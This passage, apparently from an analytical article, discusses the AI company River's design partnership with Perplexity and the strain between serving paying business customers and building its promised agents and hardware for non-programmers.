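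River also named Perplexity, the company behind an AI search engine, as a design partner. A design partner is an early customer that tries a product while it is still changing and tells the maker what it needs. Perplexity is probably a demanding one, because it had adapted open-weight models itself before River existed, including a version of DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025. Its interest suggests that the product is useful to experienced engineers. But a company without such engineers might not find the product as easy to use as River says, and design partners often get special terms or extra help.

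All of this revenue comes from developers and companies, not the individuals River's founding essay was about. It could pay for the agents and hardware meant for those individuals, which River hasn't released yet. But business customers will want faster training, more models and better support for their own machines, and River's engineers will have to choose between that work and a product for people who can't write code.
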